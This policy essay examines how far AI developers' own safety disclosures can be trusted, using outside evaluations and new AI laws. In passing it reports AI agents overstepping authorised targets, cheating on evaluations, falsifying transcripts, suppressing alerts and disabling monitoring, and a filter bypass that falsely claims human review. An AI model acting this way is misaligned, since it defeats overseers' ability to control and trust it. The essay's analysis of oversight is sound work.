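Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops early if buyers are unsure whether the seller has any results. Let p be the chance that a developer has tested its model, and assume that an untested developer cannot prove it has no results. Developers who have tested publish scores above some cut-off t and hide the rest. Buyers value a silent developer's model at

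[(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

The first part of the numerator represents developers who never tested, whose models average 50. The second represents those hiding a score below t, whose models average t/2. A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this value must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)]

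| Chance that a developer has tested | Scores below this stay hidden | Share of silent developers hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

If each developer has a 50% chance of having tested its model, one that scored 10 can stay silent and buyers will value its model at 41, because they cannot distinguish it from developers that never tested. Even if the chance of testing is 90%, nearly a quarter of the developers that have tested hide their scores.

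### Where AI departs from the theory

Buyers can be fairly sure that a leading developer has tested a new model for dangerous abilities, since most leading developers have published a framework promising to do so. Buyers know much less about narrower tests. If a developer publishes no figure for its model's accuracy in Polish, a firm that wants to process Polish invoices cannot tell whether the developer never measured it or withheld a poor result.

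The theory also assumes one score per model, but developers run many tests and choose which to publish. If a developer runs five independent tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishes only the best result, the published score will average about 83, compared with 50 across all the tests. Buyers cannot correct for this unless they know how many tests the developer ran.

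Publishing can also hurt a developer, because details can help competitors or attackers, or support a lawsuit. If that harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, developers with scores below 20 stay silent even when everyone knows they have tested. This is because a developer with a score of 20 would be left with 10 after publishing, which is the average score of those who stay silent.

The theory holds only if buyers treat silence as a warning, and many people don't. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player choose whether to reveal a number and another player guess it. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the guessers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. A firm that buys a model every year or two gets little such feedback.

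Finally, buyers penalise a developer for withholding results only when those results affect the buyers themselves. A bank cares whether a model misreads loan applications. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that would not help a stranger make a virus, so market pressure does little to make developers disclose bad results of that kind.

An average transparency score of about 41 is more consistent with selective disclosure than with full disclosure, but it does not prove that developers are hiding bad results. Many of the missing items, such as the size of a training run, are trade secrets that a developer might protect even if they made its model look good.

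### The case for voluntary disclosure

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. OpenAI noticed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research through its own use of the model, and Anthropic found its four security incidents in its own transcripts. An outside evaluator probably would not have found either problem without the company's help, and the public learned of both because the companies chose to report them.

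Developers can also publish a system card inexpensively on the day of release, because it can reuse tests they needed anyway. An outside team, by contrast, may get only a few days with the model before release. Publishing their own results also lets developers avoid the security risks of external evaluation, since no outsider needs access to the weights.

Public pressure can improve voluntary disclosure. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to put companies' reputations at stake. When companies were asked to write their own reports for the transparency index in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Raman and colleagues cite cases in which companies changed a model after a well-publicised audit, but warn that openness guarantees nothing if the people harmed have no way to seek redress.

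These advantages are greatest when the developer's interests match the reader's. A developer wants to know about faults that would drive customers away, and it gains from telling customers it has fixed them. It has less reason to look for a fault that mainly harms people who aren't customers, or to publish one it can't fix. Because a developer is free to leave out trade secrets, it can also leave out an embarrassing result, and a reader who sees only the finished card can't tell which was left out.

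## Do outside evaluations reveal more than developers' own reports?

Comparing a developer's statement with an outside result for the same model can show what the developer left out. In the published cases, outsiders seldom contradicted a developer's main conclusion. More often they found that a result depended heavily on the test conditions, or that the evidence for a conclusion was weaker than it looked. Developers also disclosed some serious problems before any outsider did.

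### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%.

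ARC Prize also measured 99.9%, but with only one of its two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, carries out its moves, and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

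| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, best result | 7.8% | Not given |

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run on OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings, but the table did not give Astra's score on the standard harness. Many news stories repeated the comparison without the caveat, including one by TNW, which later pointed out the problem in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The two figures are 92 points apart, but the gain is 55 points when both models run on the standard harness.

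OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published before Astra's launch, reports that ARC Prize's official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so a test without them can understate the performance customers get.

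ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and now publishes both scores. The Standard score is more useful to a firm choosing between suppliers, and the other score to a firm that has already chosen OpenAI and will use its memory features. OpenAI's figure was correct, but readers needed the outside test to see how much of it came from the harness.

### Whether Astra stays within its scope

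OpenAI reported at launch that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, while Sol did so 48% of the time. But in UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, Astra overstepped far more often than Sol.

Both results can be right, because the tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI gave the model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it went outside the intended target, while AISI's simulation also put outside open-source projects within reach. Training may have removed the failure that OpenAI tested for but not a related one. Astra may also have recognised one of them as a test more easily than the other. The usual product safeguards do not explain the difference, since both organisations tested without them.

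Running both models through both tests with the same tools and limits would help to tell these explanations apart. Until then, OpenAI's 0% is good evidence about one kind of overreach but not about overreach in general. A customer who read only the launch announcement could easily have thought that the problem was solved.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports argue for a conclusion, for example that a model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the first of these reports in an October 2025 pilot, during which it obtained further unpublished evidence from Anthropic. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. In its later reviews, METR judges separately whether it agrees with a claim, whether the reasoning supports it, and whether Anthropic presents the evidence clearly.

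In early 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but disputes the claim that the model could not have hidden bad intentions from Anthropic's tests. METR knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested. In its time-horizon tests, METR had found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 and five by its predecessor, but it had checked the two models differently. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

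The review also brought out an error that probably made the model look more dangerous than it was. Anthropic told METR privately that its own experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained mistakes. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

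The second case concerns Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none thought so. The model's system card had disclosed that five of the 16 at first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their views after Anthropic contacted them again. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of those five never directly answered the question. The lowest probability on the form was "<50% chance", so the other 15 answers were compatible with a probability of 49%.

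METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have rejected it based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

### A claim just below the threshold

Anthropic set itself a warning threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached it. In its most recent review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

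According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones), Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.1, which would have been much less concerning.

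METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval includes the threshold of 2, so these scores cannot establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold. That makes METR's caution look sensible, but Anthropic based the statement partly on the models it expects next, so the filing does not establish whether it had crossed the threshold by August.

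Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR mainly added a more precise figure, scores for unreleased models, and the judgement that AI itself caused most of the speed-up.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that, he thinks the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR says other evidence supported its higher figure, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's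 team.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but readers must now rely on METR's judgement where they previously relied on Anthropic's. The published evidence also includes informal polls and interviews in which employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a kind of evidence that METR had criticised in May.

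### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* summarises Anthropic's results. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly when users asked for help with something harmful. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so Anthropic's tests provided some of the missing safety information.

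OpenAI's tests exposed a different weakness in two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of the questions but also got more of them wrong. A company's model would look good by declining often if the company reported only the error rate, or by guessing if it reported only how many questions the model answered.

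Competitors have the skill to test each other's models and a reason to find fault, so Anthropic's praise for OpenAI's o3 is more credible than its criticism of GPT-4.1. Anthropic had also developed its tests largely on Claude, which could have given Claude an advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched off some safeguards for the tests, so the results describe the models and not the products customers use.

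### Flaws found by government testers

Anthropic lets the US and UK government institutes test its systems continually. It values their expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, which helps them think of attacks that a company's staff might not. In 2025 it described several flaws they had found in its filters. For example, a request could get past an early version by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned the protection instead of blocking that one technique.

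The repairs are good evidence that the flaws were real, since a company has little reason to redesign a filter that works. They do not show that Anthropic had misled anyone, because it had not publicly claimed that these early filters were secure. It is also unknown whether Anthropic's own testers would have found the same flaws a week later.

An outside review can also improve a developer's method even when it finds no flaw in the model. After the outside review of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Developers rarely publish such a record, which lets readers see what the review changed.

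### Problems that developers disclosed first

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. These were the first three of four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts. The break-in at Hugging Face had been reported earlier that month, which may have encouraged Anthropic to check them.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had overlooked. The company also revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

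Developers can disclose unfavorable results even in a launch announcement. In one, OpenAI wrote that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring.

Outside tests can also go wrong, as happened with AISI's "Zero Energy" network and METR's time horizon for Sol. When a developer and an outside evaluator disagree, there is therefore reason to examine both tests.

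### How far to trust the published cases

Readers see only published outside results. Excerpts from OpenAI's contracts require evaluators to submit their work for written approval and to keep results from unreleased models confidential. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto METR's review of another part of the August risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the approval process. But if Anthropic had vetoed a review, readers would not be able to see it for comparison. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

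METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the two earlier reports. This was a partial safeguard, because outsiders could have noticed if a review never appeared. A small evaluator lacks this protection if nobody knows it is working on an evaluation.

Selection can also make developers look worse than they are, because disagreements attract more attention than confirmations and evaluators choose to examine claims they already doubt. If METR finds a serious weakness in an Anthropic survey it selected for review, that does not show that Anthropic's other claims have similar weaknesses. The published cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often developers make misleading statements.

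The cases support three possible benefits of outside evaluation to different degrees:

- **Checking claims.** This has the best support, because readers can compare the statement with the result. The survey and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are clear examples.
- **Finding new flaws.** The government institutes' work is good evidence that this happens, but nobody knows how many of the flaws the developers would have found in time.
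- **Making developers more careful.** The evidence here is weak. Anthropic corrected reports after METR criticised them, but that is a response to a check and not preparation for one. In March 2026, METR told Anthropic that it was overstating the survey result. A similar statement was still in another Anthropic report in late April.

The pollution trial in Gujarat makes greater care by developers plausible, although the factories there faced a regulator that could punish them.

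### How to measure each benefit

To measure how many new flaws outsiders find, a developer could first give a third party a dated list of every flaw it knows about. An outside team and an extra team of the developer's own staff would then test the same model with the same access and working hours, without seeing each other's results. Judges who did not know which team had filed each report would remove duplicates and rate how serious each flaw was. The extra internal team is needed because outsiders might find new flaws simply because more people are testing, not because they are outsiders.

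To measure what outside evaluation adds, researchers could withhold a random half of the outside reports of minor flaws for a month and count how many of those flaws the developer finds unaided. They would report serious flaws to the developer immediately. If the developer found 15 of 20 withheld flaws, the outside team would have found five that the developer missed, though earlier warning of the other 15 could still have been useful.

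To measure how often claims fail, evaluators would need to choose claims from system cards at random rather than pick the weakest. They would rerun each test twice, once with the developer's settings to catch misreported results, and once with settings chosen in advance to catch results that depend on unusual conditions. Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 would pass the first check and fail the second. The evaluators would also have to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure. If 6 of 60 claims failed, Wilson's formula would give a range of about 5% to 20% for the true failure rate.

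To test whether developers are more careful when they expect to be checked, researchers have to vary that expectation. They could randomly assign each upcoming release to one of two groups and tell the developer which one. Outsiders would check 90% of the claims in one group and 10% in the other, choosing the claims at random only after publication. The checked claims would then be representative of their group, and a lower error rate in the 90% group would be evidence that developers had taken more care.

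Such a study would have to be large. If frequent checks cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 checked claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 10% of the second group's claims were checked, that group would need 2,000 published claims, or 20 releases with 100 claims each. Claims from the same release often share the same mistakes, so the study would need even more claims. The leading developers would probably need several years to produce enough releases. They could also lower their error rates by publishing fewer or vaguer claims, so researchers would have to measure that too.

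## What does the law now require?

A developer can comply with most current AI laws without letting an outsider test its models. Four separate duties are easy to confuse:

- publishing information, such as a safety plan or a summary of the training data
- reporting incidents to a public authority
- evaluating a model, which the developer's own staff can do
- letting an outsider evaluate it.

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require developers to publish information and report incidents. The EU also requires them to evaluate their most powerful models. The American states mostly require developers to write and follow their own plans for assessing risk. None of these laws has a general requirement that outsiders test a model before its release.

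| Rule | Main duty | Who is covered | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Publish a training-data summary; inform firms that build on the model | Developers that offer models in the EU | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ training operations | Same | Same |
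| EU Code of Practice | Have outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions | Developers that sign | August 2025 | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and release reports; report incidents within 15 days | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state approves expert auditors | Auditors that apply | January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Loss of approval |
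| California AB 1405 | Register before selling certain AI audits | AI auditors | January 1, 2029 | Removal from the register; referral for enforcement |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and reports; report incidents within 72 hours | Mainly developers above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit | Audits apply above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

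### The European Union

The AI Act requires a developer to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Developers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. For models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

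Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests. The Act's introductory recitals mention both internal and independent external testing, so the article does not by itself require a developer to use external evaluators.

The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. It is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, they agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

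- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one whose risk the developer has already assessed and accepted.
- The developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations, a developer could plausibly use the second exception for a specialised risk.

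Under the chapter, the access evaluators should get depends on the risk and the evaluation method. It can include word probabilities, internal activations, gradients, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator testing for hidden behaviour therefore has a stronger case for white-box access than one running multiple-choice questions. But the developer makes the first judgement about what access is appropriate, and may consider the security of its model weights.

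After release, developers that sign the chapter must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, again except for models that are similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators a stronger right to publish than SecureBio has at Anthropic.

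Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those are insufficient to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It may request access to the model through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the American state laws described here gives an authority comparable power to test a model without the developer's invitation.

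A developer that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply with the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 say that such developers must explain how they comply by other means and may receive more requests for information. Under the same guidelines, most product makers do not take on a developer's duties. A firm that retrains someone else's model generally takes them on only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

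### California and New York

*California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders were involved. A developer that used no outsiders can comply by saying so.

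California passed two more laws on auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will approve "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Such an organization may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment terms cannot depend on the result. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one. An audit would count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from the model but would not decide the case, which gives developers a modest reason to get one.

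AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business relationship would likely impair their objectivity. The register could make it harder for an unqualified firm to sell a reassuring report, but neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

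Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, but the final law dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Amendments the governor signed in March 2026 cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the duties could become more detailed.

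The fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois would be $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, or 3%.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from having companies document their safety processes to having them show that the processes work.

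Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety plan and release reports, whether it follows the plan, and whether its internal controls are adequate. A developer that promises little should pass if it does what it promised. The Act does not require the auditor to test a model.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor could still lose next year's contract after a harsh report. The Act has no equivalent of the random assignment or repeated measurements used in the Gujarat trial.

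The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The copies it must send to the state under the Act are also redacted, but it must describe and justify what it removed.

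### Would these laws have caught the Hugging Face incident?

If SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, as Goyal and colleagues say, the likely reason is its narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognises four kinds, which the Illinois Act repeats:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk must be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
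- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

There are no reports that the break-in killed or injured anyone, or caused damage on that scale. Deception is the definition that fits best, because some agents falsified their own transcripts. They were taking part in a test, but it was designed to measure how well they could exploit software, not to make them deceive OpenAI. The answer therefore depends on whether their behaviour showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way, and the developer makes the first judgement.

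Illinois's shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days, would have made no difference, because the same events would fall outside both laws. Even a mandatory report would have given the authorities little information, because Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a short description. METR's investigation provided far more, and no law required OpenAI to allow it.

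Developers that sign the EU's Code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But the AI Act's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and nearly all the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The few copies of GPT-5.6 Sol may have been enough to trigger the reporting duty.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

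IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the suit's two claims, both made under general laws much older than SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

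Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 cases, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently. The orders he seeks, which could matter more, would require OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

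OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (full reply in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

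Part of the state's case relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. Bonta cites the company's October report that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. If the suit succeeds, other developers may decide to record and publish less. That risk is a good reason to make such disclosures compulsory, so that a company would break the law by staying silent.

### The White House Accord and the federal bill

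On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The promise in the White House AI accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could so keep its promise by hiring a lenient evaluator for a narrow review. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

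A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Members of both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. The office of his co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a weaker version of the bill replaced those state laws, developers could face fewer duties than they do now.

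### Should outside evaluation be compulsory?

Opponents argue that the field is not ready. BSA, a software industry association, called a state system for approving auditors premature, even after lawmakers had made SB 813 voluntary. Experienced evaluators are also scarce.

The severity of the shortage depends on what the law requires. If the six companies that signed the Accord each needed a three-month compliance audit every year, two teams could do all the work. Testing every major model for biological, cyber and other risks before release would require many more specialists, often at short notice. A law can also create the capacity it requires if it allows enough time. Illinois has given auditors about 18 months to prepare.

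Cost is a weaker objection to the American laws. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a limited audit is $600,000, which is at most 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that would be audited under Illinois's law. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so it could include a start-up with little revenue, although the Code lets smaller companies ask the Commission's AI Office for help. Registration could also burden small auditors, because California's law requires auditors to pay fees towards the cost of the register. In *AB 1405* (2025), the state's Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

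Box-ticking is a more serious danger. Many safety plans say only that the developer "may consider" a step, so an Illinois auditor could find full compliance even if the developer never took the step.

The FRONTIER Act's supporters want to judge verifiers by their results. Under the bill, the government would license competing verifiers, all of which would apply the same standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. A verifier whose work failed in practice could lose its licence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and campaigns for it, argues that a fixed testing method would soon be out of date. That is probably true, but competition can reward leniency if developers choose their own verifiers. Revoking a licence after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm, and Fathom wants the government to have more power to act earlier.

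The main argument for legal requirements is that companies can withdraw voluntary promises. Four leading developers have already weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and embedded evaluators work by invitation. A developer in Illinois will still be able to weaken its safety plan, but it will have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and it will not be able to cancel its next audit even if the last one went badly.
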